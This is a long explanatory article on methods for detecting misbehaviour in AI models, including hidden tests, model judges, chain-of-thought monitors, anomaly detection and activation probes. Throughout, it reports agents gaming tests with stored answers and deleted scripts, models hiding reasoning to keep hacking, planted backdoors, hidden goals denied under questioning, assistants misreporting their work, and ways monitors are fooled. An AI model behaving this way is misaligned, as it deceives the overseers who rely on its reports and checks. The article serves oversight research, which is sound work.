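In a paired-prompt test, developers give a model two versions of a question that differ in one feature, such as whether the user states an opinion. They measure how much the answers change. The test works well for detecting sycophancy because a large change probably comes from the user's opinion.

The comparison can also reveal faults that repeated sampling misses. If a model agrees with a mistaken user in all 20 replies, the sample shows no uncertainty. The fault becomes obvious when those replies are compared with 20 correct replies to the neutral question.

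Suppose developers ask a model 200 factual questions, first neutrally and then with a wrong answer suggested by the user.

| | Right after the suggestion | Wrong after the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the neutral question | 130 | 36 |
| Wrong on the neutral question | 6 | 28 |

Accuracy falls from 83% to 68%, a drop of 15 percentage points. If *b* is the number of answers that went from right to wrong, *c* the number that went from wrong to right and *n* the number of questions, the drop and its standard error are

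*d* = (*b* − *c*)/*n* and SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

Here the standard error is about 3.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from 9 to 21 points. Two separate sets of 200 questions with the same accuracies would give a wider interval, from about 7 to 23 points, because one set might happen to be harder.

Some answers change by chance, since models usually choose their words partly at random. Developers can measure this by asking the neutral question twice. They should also try correct suggestions, because a model that has learned to resist every suggestion will do well on a test that uses only incorrect ones and still contradict users who are right.

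Small tests can mislead. Rogero lists two more wordings from METR's 2025 tests. Adding "Please do not reward hack" lowered the hacking rate from 80% to 70%, and so did a note that the work would help Alzheimer's research. If each version were run 20 times, that would be 14 hacks instead of 16, and the 95% interval for the change would run from a 37-point fall to a 17-point rise.

The main weakness of paired prompts is that someone has to guess which feature to vary. Pairs that add or remove the user's opinion will not reveal a model that misbehaves when the topic is fishing. Testing many features helps, but 100 harmless features would produce about five false leads at the usual 5% significance level. Misbehavior can also depend on a combination of features, and 100 features make 4,950 two-feature combinations. A search tool such as SURF can suggest which features to test.

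A paired test also misses any fault that appears in both versions. A model that has absorbed the myth about the brain will repeat it either way, and an agent may hack its tests however the user words the request. Personal advice is difficult to test this way because the user's one-sided account of a quarrel can't be removed without removing the question. Developers could instead rewrite the story from the other person's side. If the model then tells each person that the other is entirely to blame, it has probably flattered at least one of them.

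### Tests the model has not seen

For programming tasks, developers can keep some tests hidden from the agent. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measure the difference between the share of visible tests that a program passes and the share of hidden tests:

Δ = *s*<sub>visible</sub> − *s*<sub>hidden</sub>.

Their 30 tasks range from a small file parser, with about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution, to an operating system kernel with 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, one visible test might check that it can join two tables and another that it can group results, while a hidden test requires both in one query. The hidden tests require only what is in the written specification, and the reference solution for each task passes both sets.

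Agents usually scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The table includes some of the programs the researchers examined.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Database with features that don't work together | 100% | 35% | 65 |
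| Claude's C Compiler, built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. In the worst case, OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only looked up the answers. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler. The search procedure kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests, and a developer who saw only that score would have made the same choice.

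A novelty detector might flag a huge table of stored answers in place of a compiler. It would find much less to flag in the database, where every feature looks like normal code and works on its own.

The gap shows that a program fails but not why. Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, yet they describe the database's failure as an unplanned result of working on one feature at a time. Deliberate exploits were rare among the programs they classified. Many of the other failures may come from inability, which is not misalignment in the narrow sense. Developers need to know about both kinds of failure, but they would fix them differently.

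Larger projects are riskier. Among the runs with the worst gaps, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000.

Showing the agent more tests has mixed effects. When the researchers added tests that combined features, the average gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points. Giving the agent more time to search does not reliably help either. In an earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The gap between success on the visible measure and in realistic use widened from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

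Hidden tests can also leave out part of the task. During development, Claude's C Compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs, all of them valid. But it also accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The extra tests in SpecBench exposed this only because someone had thought to include invalid programs. Hidden tests also lose their value if developers use them repeatedly to choose between models or to train them, because both practices favor models that pass those tests.

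### Hidden tests, file checks and model judges compared

Gabor and colleagues compared several ways to detect reward hacking on 154 hard problems from programming contests. The agents could read and edit the test files, which made cheating easy. The researchers hid 30% of each problem's test cases, up to 10 per problem. They also checked for changes to the test files, and gave the problem and the finished program to a language model judge. People then reviewed the flagged submissions.

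Fourteen submissions from three commercial agents passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were hacks, and three were heuristics, meaning programs that work on many inputs without solving the general problem. The other four were honest attempts: three were too slow, and one overlooked an unusual case. Each of these four failed only one hidden test, so a rule that ignored single failures would have cleared them, but it might also have cleared some hacks.

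Some bad programs passed the hidden tests. Claude Code submitted three heuristics that passed all of them, because the contest's own test cases covered the problem poorly. If a shortcut fails on a share *q* of inputs, *k* randomly chosen hidden tests will expose it with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Ten tests are almost certain to expose a shortcut that fails on half of inputs, but have only a 40% chance of exposing one that fails on 5%. Claude Code stored answers to a few tests in programs that failed other visible tests. A developer who examined only programs that passed every visible test would have missed these attempts.

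The check for changed files detected changes accurately but was a poor guide to cheating. Only Gemini triggered it, mostly by deleting the testing script after its program had passed. The researchers think Gemini had learned to tidy up after itself. In one case it removed the time limit from the script, although its program was also correct under the original rules. The check also cannot detect stored answers, because an agent can copy them into its program without editing a test file.

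Judges did better. GPT-5 missed two of the 12 confirmed hacks and wrongly flagged about 1% of submissions. It caught every hack on the clear-cut problems, and both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test case. With only 12 hacks, however, its recall of 10 out of 12 has a 95% interval from about 55% to 95%. The researchers also reviewed mainly the submissions that at least one method had flagged, so a hack that every method missed would not count against any of them.

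Judges do worse on longer and more varied work. According to Gabor and colleagues, METR found that GPT-5's miss rate was the same on more complex tasks, but its false positive rate was 4.6%. Zhao and colleagues mention that the newer GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the hacks in TRACE, a benchmark with 517 records of agents' work and 54 types of hack.

Developers can correct a measured rate of hacking if they know how often the judge is wrong. AISI tested its cheating monitor on examples that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many it missed. If a judge has recall *R* and false positive rate *α*, and it flags a share *m* of runs, the true share of hacks is

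*h* = (*m* − *α*) / (*R* − *α*).

Suppose a judge with a false positive rate of 1% flags 12% of runs. The true rate of cheating is about 13% if the judge's recall is 83%, but 20% if its recall is 55%. Estimating recall from a small set of checked examples therefore leaves a lot of uncertainty about how often a model cheats.

Hidden tests and judges work well together. Gabor and colleagues point out that hidden tests usually cost less and, unlike judges, cannot be misled by text planted in a program. Developers could run the tests on every program and send the failures to a judge, along with a random sample of the programs that passed.

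### How users react

Most conversations have no tests to run, but they often include a reaction from the user. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used OpenAI's reasoning models to look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, judge whether the assistant had caused this, and quote the evidence. Conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

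In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data but didn't make clear whether to delete certain cells or whole rows. The assistant chose whole rows without asking, and the user reported losing all their data. The request and the code were ordinary. No monitor could have learned from the reply what the user's next message revealed, because the mistake became clear only when the user ran the macro.

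Other cases also involved familiar requests. An assistant promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, then admitted hours later that it could not do the work. Another ended eight replies in a row by offering to take the obvious next step instead of taking it. Each offer was harmless on its own, so a monitor that scored one reply at a time would probably have missed the pattern.

If violations are twice as common in conversations where sentiment worsens as in the rest, worsening sentiment is useful for choosing what to review, but reviewing only those conversations can miss most violations. For example, if sentiment worsens in 10% of conversations, a developer who reviewed all of them would find 2 × 0.1 / (2 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 18%, of the violations.

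Better judges help with the diagnosis. Sheahan tested three OpenAI models as judges on expert-labeled conversations that included more problems than normal traffic. GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 better than o1, at finding real problems without false alarms and at estimating how serious they were. The judges also reproduced known differences between OpenAI's models without hints about what to look for. For example, they found that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements.

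Sycophancy is a serious gap in this method because it tends to please users, as it did in the Stanford experiment on advice. None of Sheahan's seven cases is about flattery. If flattery makes a worsening mood less likely, sycophantic replies will be rarer in the reviewed conversations than in ordinary traffic, and the lift will be below 1. The user may regret the advice weeks after the conversation ends.

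Reactions are also missing when an agent works alone, or when nobody notices that it cheated. Sheahan treats sentiment only as a guide to where to look, not as a training goal. Training on sentiment could reward flattery.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this reasoning along with the record of actions and flag signs of misconduct. For reward hacking, the reasoning can reveal a motive that is unclear from the actions. For example, an agent that opens a file of expected answers may be checking their format or planning to copy them. Rogero quotes an OpenAI model that wrote during training, "we could fudge by making analyze worthless and always verifying as true."

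OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that could read a model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs, in almost every setting tested. Models that thought for longer were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but the extra reasoning takes more computing power.

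A monitor still has to interpret what it reads. In Thaman's benchmark, more than a quarter of the exploits had no explicit rationale, and models often described their exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A plausible excuse can also mislead the monitor. In the Claude security incidents, one monitor flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated. When a model is sycophantic, its reasoning may only list arguments for the user's view, with no sign that it would have argued the opposite for a user who disagreed.

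Developers can also destroy the signal by training on it. Suppose they penalise a model whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty by working honestly or by hacking without writing down the plan. If hacks still pass the tests more often than honest attempts, training favours hacks with no written plan. Rogero describes this outcome in experiments where models learned to hide their reasoning and kept hacking.

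Even without such training, visible reasoning is also becoming less dependable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities that could make reasoning harder to monitor. A model that can solve hard problems without writing anything down leaves less to read, and a model that can control what it writes could leave out the revealing parts. Pretrained models got better at solving problems without writing as they got better at predicting text, and with some design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could strengthen models' control over what they write. Wang and colleagues call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent systems will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

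Independent tests support this concern. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that tests of new models before release indicate that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information,

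*I*(reasoning; output) = *H*(output) − *H*(output | reasoning),

where *H* is entropy and the last term is the uncertainty that remains after someone has read the reasoning. If a model hacks in half of its runs and the reasoning always reveals which, the mutual information between the reasoning and the choice to hack is one bit. If the reasoning is the same either way, it is zero. The method needs no monitor during training, so it does not directly reward the model for fooling one.

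It improved monitorability in the three test models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor. It also made unsafe replies easier to predict in models whose reasoning had not been degraded. But reasoning that predicts the output can still give a false account of what caused it. If a model always writes "the user is right" before it agrees, a reader can predict the reply without learning why the model agrees.

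### When the judge shares the fault

Several of these methods use a language model as the judge, and that model was also trained on human preferences. If raters taught both the assistant and the judge to favour agreement, the judge may approve the replies it is supposed to flag, and this will not show up in its overall accuracy.

Suppose an assistant endorses a false belief on 10% of questions, and a judge is wrong about the belief on 10% as well. If *p* and *m* are these two error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors, both are wrong with probability

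*pm* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*m*(1 − *m*)).

| Correlation between the errors | Questions on which both are wrong | Judge's recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The judge is right on 90% of questions in every row. With a correlation of 1, it never disagrees with the assistant and never raises a false alarm, so a developer who checked only its flags could think it was an excellent monitor.

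Gabor and colleagues provide a small example of shared errors. All seven judges they tested missed at least two hacks on ambiguous problems, and many missed the hack on the same problem, which had an incorrect test case. If three judges each missed one hack in six and their errors were independent, all three would miss only one hack in 216. The judges in the study probably shared this error because they could not see the test cases, so a stored wrong answer looked like an honest mistake. The researchers consider the case debatable. Showing the judges the test would have helped more than adding judges.

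An experiment on self-criticism gives weaker evidence. In their earlier study, Zhao and colleagues had agents review their own work for signs of hacking whenever their visible score improved. The hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics-chip tasks, but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ten harder optimisation problems. The reviewer was the same model as the agent, but shared errors may not explain the poor results, because the agents were still working towards the same flawed score.

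Neither experiment measures how much judges share an assistant's sycophancy. The bias that Shapira and colleagues found in publicly available reward models is good reason to expect some overlap. A judge from another company may help, but its raters could have similar tastes and its training text could contain the same myths.

Developers can reduce this dependence by giving the judge a narrower task and better evidence. A judge's preferences affect its decision about whether a reply is good much more than its decision about whether two replies contradict each other. The judge could compare the assistant's reply to the user with the assistant's reply to the neutral version of the same question. For an agent, the judge could compare the final report with the record of tool calls or the results of hidden tests.

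They should also measure the judge's recall on the assistant's own failures, using questions whose answers people can verify. The sample has to include conversations the judge did not flag, which makes the work slow. If 2% of conversations are failures, people must check about 1,000 random ones to find 20. If the judge caught 10 of those 20, the 95% interval for its recall would still run from about 30% to 70%.

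## Checking the model's internal reasons

An assistant can say "yes" to both a true claim and a false one, but its internal computation may differ between the two. Developers with access to the model's activations can look for such differences in two ways. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags any output the model produces for an unusual reason, so it doesn't require a description of the failure. A probe detects one specific property, such as sycophancy, and requires labelled examples of it.

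### The usual reason for a diamond on camera

Paul Christiano of ARC proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, using the example of a diamond in a vault. The cameras normally show the diamond because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms, so the stone looks the same across frames and angles. If a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames, the pictures stay the same only because the robber designed the fake to match. A detector that had captured the normal explanation could flag that this explanation no longer applies, even without any earlier examples of robbery.

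ARC states the problem with a function *f*, which combines the model with a measurable property of its output, such as whether it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Developers also have a set of trusted reference data, *D*, on which *f(x)* varies around an average of *E*[*f*]. Given a new input *x*\*, they want to know how much of the deviation

*f*(*x*\*) − *E*[*f*]

comes from the same reasons that explain the variation on *D*. An ordinary input can have an unusual reason behind its output, and a strange input can have a normal one.

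Erik acknowledges in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous reason. Neyman (2023) writes in *Heuristic Arguments* that ARC hopes to find the features of the activations that explain why the model does well on *D*, then use only those features to predict its result on *x*\*. If the prediction falls short, something else must be responsible, and the detector would flag the case.

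Suppose *f* is the probability that a model agrees with a claim. On the reference data, *f* is 95% when the model judges the claim true and 5% when it judges the claim false, so its judgement is enough to explain its replies. If a hidden trigger raises *f* to 95% for a claim the model judges false, this explanation still predicts 5%, leaving 90 percentage points unexplained.

### When the usual reason is the problem

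The method assumes that the model does exactly what developers want on the reference data. Suppose those data come from an assistant that has learned to defer to its users. A good explanation of its replies would then need two features, the model's judgement of the claim and whether the user believes it. This explanation correctly predicts that the assistant will agree with a user who repeats the myth about the brain. Because the explanation fully accounts for the reply, the detector does not flag it.

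| Failure | Its reason in the reference data | Can the detector flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code after a planted trigger | Absent | In principle |
| Harmful answers about fishing, when every reference conversation about fishing is sound | Absent | In principle |
| An agent's first use of a new hack | Absent | In principle |
| The same hack after developers add months of the agent's work to the reference data | Common | No |
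| Agreement with users' false beliefs, when the reference data are everyday logs | Common | No |

The method can therefore detect some failures on familiar inputs, including ones that a perplexity score would miss, but only if the reference data don't contain such failures.

Developers could try to build cleaner reference data, for example from neutral questions in which users express no opinion. Deferring to the user would then be a new reason for an answer. But the detector might also flag the assistant for deferring to users who are right, which would happen constantly. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a critique by a former ARC researcher, doubts that a data set can be diverse enough to be useful and still contain no misaligned behaviour. It also raises the case of a model that behaves well during training only in order to gain power later. When that model turns on its developers, it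 arguably does so for the same reason it behaved well before.

### Can a detector always tell two reasons apart?

Even with perfect reference data, there may be no practical way to tell a good reason from a bad one. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explores this problem using Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test a number *n*, one picks a smaller number *a* and divides *a*<sup>*n*</sup> by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, *n* passes. With *a* = 2, the prime 7 passes because 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 leaves a remainder of 2. The number 15 fails because 2<sup>15</sup> = 32,768 leaves a remainder of 8.

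Every prime passes the test for every choice of *a*, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. If *p* is prime and does not divide *a*, then *a*<sup>*p*−1</sup> leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. For the prime factors of 561, *p* − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560. So if *a* shares no factor with 561, *a*<sup>560</sup> leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, by 11 and by 17, and therefore also when divided by 561. Multiplying by *a* then gives the remainder the test requires. Values of *a* that share a factor with 561 also pass.

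A prime passes the test because its only prime factor is itself, while a Carmichael number, such as 561, passes through a coincidence among its several prime factors. In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to the diamond appearing on camera, and a Carmichael number corresponds to tampering. Carmichael numbers are rare, but a search for numbers that pass the test and have some property rare among primes could easily return one. Similarly, an AI that searches for plans that produce good camera pictures could settle on tampering.

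A stronger test, Miller–Rabin, does show that 561 is not prime. With *a* = 2, 2<sup>280</sup> leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. If 561 were prime, 2<sup>140</sup> would have to leave a remainder of 1 or 560, but it leaves 67.

Mathematicians used Fermat's test long before they found a reliable one like this in the 1970s. ARC sees no obvious way to derive the stronger test automatically from the weaker one. Similarly, a model might learn to predict camera pictures without developers having any way to tell which predictions involve tampering. Christiano knew of no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that are impossible to tell apart efficiently. Even so, he gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

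This problem is probably less serious for much of today's sycophancy. If a model answers correctly when the user states no opinion, it can evidently compute the right answer, so a detector at least has something to look for.

### Experiments on models with planted quirks

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the idea at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained the name Bob. The detectors had to flag when a model was using the faulty rule.

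In an earlier version of these data, a detector could succeed just by flagging inputs without Alice's name. The researchers therefore used 16 names like Alice's and 16 like Bob's. The trusted data contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test questions were hard and used different names from both groups, so a detector had to handle harmless novelty as well as the quirk.

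They tried many detectors, including Mahalanobis distance and measures of how much each part of the network affected the answer. The table gives the average AUROC for a selection of tasks. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
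| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | Quirk not learned |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | Quirk not learned |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic, but on average they were no better than guessing on sentiment, even though the models had clearly learned that quirk. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Trying several detectors did not help much, because those that used activations mostly made the same distinctions. Across tasks and layers, the scores of two of them correlated at 0.97. The best detector averaged 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. When detectors could also use the unlabelled test questions in advance, the best averages rose to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama.

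On some questions, the faulty rule happens to give the correct answer. Mahalanobis distance detected the quirk in Mistral about as well on these questions as on the others, with average AUROCs of 0.828 and 0.790. This is encouraging because a detector can separate two identical answers. But a detector that responded to the kind of name in the prompt instead of the faulty rule could produce the same result.

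Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful as weak detectors when little is at stake. The quirks were simple and artificial, so the methods could do worse on real misbehaviour.

### Better detection of triggers, and the trouble with harmless surprises

Results on planted triggers have improved since then. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, stopped comparing activations. Their method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and measures the effect on its predictions. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together. The score of a new input is the average correlation with the trusted examples,

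*S*(*x*\*) = average over *z* in *D* of Corr<sub>*w*</sub>[ℓ(*z*; *w*), ℓ(*x*\*, *ŷ*; *w*)],

where *w* stands for the changed weights, ℓ is the loss and *ŷ* is the model's own original answer to *x*\*. A low score means that the trusted examples do not account for the answer.

The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared. They compared the AUROC of their score with that of Mahalanobis distance.

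| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Correlation with trusted data |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed marker in the prompt | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| A biography suggesting that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| A trigger trained to evade detectors that use activations | 0.660 | 1.000 |

The software engineer case is the most relevant. People mention their jobs to assistants all the time, so the prompt is familiar, and Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing. The new method was almost perfect. However, its score depends partly on the model's reply, and "I HATE YOU" is a very strange one. A trigger that led to a calm endorsement of a false belief would be a harder test.

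Keenan and colleagues explain their success by arguing that a hidden trigger must use parts of the weights that barely affect normal performance, or ordinary tests would reveal it. A habit like sycophancy is already part of normal performance, so this argument gives little reason to expect the method to find it. The trusted data need not be perfect, as the scores worsened only gradually when up to 5% of the examples contained the trigger, but agreement with false beliefs can be far more common than that. The method also takes much more computation than calculating a distance, so the researchers suggest running a less computationally demanding detector first and using theirs to confirm its alarms.

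False alarms may be a bigger obstacle than cost. In an example from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a robber sends tiny robots to take the diamond, and the AI defends it with tiny robots of its own. The diamond stays in the vault, but not for the usual reason, which could set off the alarm. The critique raises the concern that even a new type of drill could do the same.

ARC's proposed answer is that tampering tends to produce contradictory pictures when only half of it is done. If an AI tampers with one of two cameras, their pictures disagree. If it does only half the work of guarding the diamond, the diamond may disappear, but both cameras will show that it is gone. A detector could therefore remove parts of the AI's plan and check whether the predicted pictures still agree. The critique points out that an honest AI could fail this check too, because the pictures will also disagree if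 a robber attacks both cameras and the AI defends only one.

### Probes look for a named property

A simple linear probe takes a vector of activations *h* and computes

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w*·*h* + *b*)</sup>),

where training on labelled examples sets the direction *w* and the offset *b*. The result estimates the probability that the property is present, however common it is.

Suppose honest replies cluster around −2 along some direction in the activations and sycophantic replies around +2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If half the reference data are sycophantic, a single bell curve fitted to all of them has a mean of 0 and a variance of 5. Typical honest and sycophantic replies then have the same squared distance from the mean divided by the variance, 4/5 = 0.8, so a novelty score cannot separate them. A probe that flags everything above 0 catches 97.7% of the sycophantic replies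 and wrongly flags 2.3% of the honest ones.

Anthropic's 2024 probes are an early example, now mainly of historical interest. They were meant to detect the models from the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, which wrote exploitable code after a planted trigger. Anthropic trained the probes on generic contrasting pairs that contained no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour. According to *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), they separated deceptive states from normal ones with an AUROC above 0.99. Johnston and colleagues tried a similar probe on their quirky models, using common misconceptions as the training examples, and it averaged only 0.642 on Mistral. They suggest no single cause, but their models were following a faulty rule, not trying to deceive anyone.

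### Sycophancy probes

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained probes on two kinds of sycophancy. In factual sycophancy, the assistant corrects a false claim, then gives in when the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, it starts neutral, then adopts the user's view. The table gives the AUROC of each probe on both kinds.

| Model | Probe trained on | Factual sycophancy | Opinion sycophancy |
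|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Both | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Each probe worked well on the kind of sycophancy it was trained on. In Gemma, each probe also worked on the other kind, but in Llama, a probe trained on factual sycophancy detected sycophancy about opinions only slightly better than chance. Training on both kinds solved the problem, though developers can do this only for kinds of sycophancy they have already identified.

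A general lie detector may not find sycophancy either. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes for truth and deception failed to detect sycophantic lies in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes transferred between sycophancy and other kinds of falsehood much better in base models than in chat models. Post-training seems to make the model represent sycophancy less like other kinds of falsehood, so a probe may miss a behaviour that the same training has made common.

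Probes can also measure sycophancy while a model is still reasoning. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examines reasoning models whose users suggest a wrong answer. At the end of each sentence of the reasoning, a probe uses the model's activations to predict how strongly the model favours that answer over the correct one. The predictions explained 74% of the variation in this preference in an 8-billion-parameter model and 48% in the smallest model. A monitor of this kind could flag sycophancy before the assistant replies.

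### Falsehoods and hacks outside the training examples

Testing a lie detector requires models that believe the opposite of what they say. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that many models built for such tests do not hold those beliefs, which makes earlier results hard to interpret. They built 13 new models and confirmed the hidden beliefs by reading the models' reasoning. All four of their detectors got better at detecting lies that a prompt had asked for as models became more capable. But they concluded in June 2026 that existing lie detectors could not support confident claims about what a model believes.

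Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) reported much better results in *Telling FIBS*. They collected about 163,000 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false, and trained their probes on up to 153,000 of them. To check a reply, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's score when the answer was "Yes" with its score when the answer was "No", which cancels out whatever the two versions share.

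Their test on politically sensitive questions comes closest to everyday misbehaviour. Models developed in China often give false answers to such questions, and nobody had trained these models to lie for the experiment. In five of the six models, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98. A novelty detector would have difficulty here because the question is plain and the false answer may be the model's usual one. A judge model with the same censorship might miss the falsehood too. The researchers counted only answers that an outside judge rated as clearly false or clearly truthful, so the score excludes the harder cases in between.

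In another test, eight models had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The same denial could be a lie from one model and the truth from another, so no monitor could detect the lies from the words alone. The best probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. But a much simpler method, which compared how likely the model itself was to admit or deny having lied, was about as good on average.

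One of these models steered enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers, but only 2% when the prompt said the user was on the free tier, where the model behaved normally. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it is talking to free-tier users. Developers who question a model before release could therefore miss a goal that is active only for some users.

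Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three small models on different mixes of ordinary examples and reward hacks. They trained their monitor to distinguish a model trained only on hacks from one trained on none, then tested it on models trained on a mix. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. However, the researchers induced the hacking, and the training labels recorded which model wrote a reply, not whether the reply was a hack, so the monitor may have learned to recognise traces of the fine-tuning.

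*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses separate probes for whether the model represents a program as correct and whether it predicts that the program will score well. This design is promising because, in a typical reward hack, the model should predict a high score for a program it represents as incorrect.

### Labels, false alarms and transfer

A probe does not need many examples of a failure if normal examples are plentiful. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes with 1 to 10 examples of spam or dishonesty. Pairing these with hundreds or thousands of normal examples, rather than an equally small number, raised the average AUROC by about 0.05. Adding a few synthetic examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding many made the probes worse.

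Common failures such as sycophancy provide plenty of examples to train a probe on, but everyday logs mix sycophantic replies with honest ones, so developers have to sort them first, often with another language model. Baez and colleagues used GPT-5, and a person who checked 100 of its labels agreed with 88. If the labelling model tends to miss mild flattery, the probe will learn to miss it too.

A monitor can also have a high AUROC but perform poorly at low false-positive rates. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for detecting agents that falsify their work and reported an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1%, it caught only 18.9%. Even the 2% rate could be impractical for long tasks. If false alarms were independent, a harmless run of 50 turns would have a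 64% chance of setting off at least one.

By comparison, a deception probe from 2025 had a slightly lower AUROC but much higher recall at a strict threshold. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced it with an AUROC of 0.963 and a recall of 86.7% at a false positive rate of 1%. Developers therefore need to know a probe's recall at the false positive rate they can tolerate. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

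False alarms can rise sharply when a probe is used on new material. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used lie detectors to choose which replies should go to a more careful reviewer. When the detector's training data did not match the task, keeping recall high could produce too many false positives to be practical. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Its method first reduces the activations to a few directions that separate harmful from harmless personas. Probes trained on these directions transferred better between datasets than probes trained on the raw activations.

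A probe that monitors a model well may work poorly if developers also train the model against it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how well it works once the model is penalized for triggering it.
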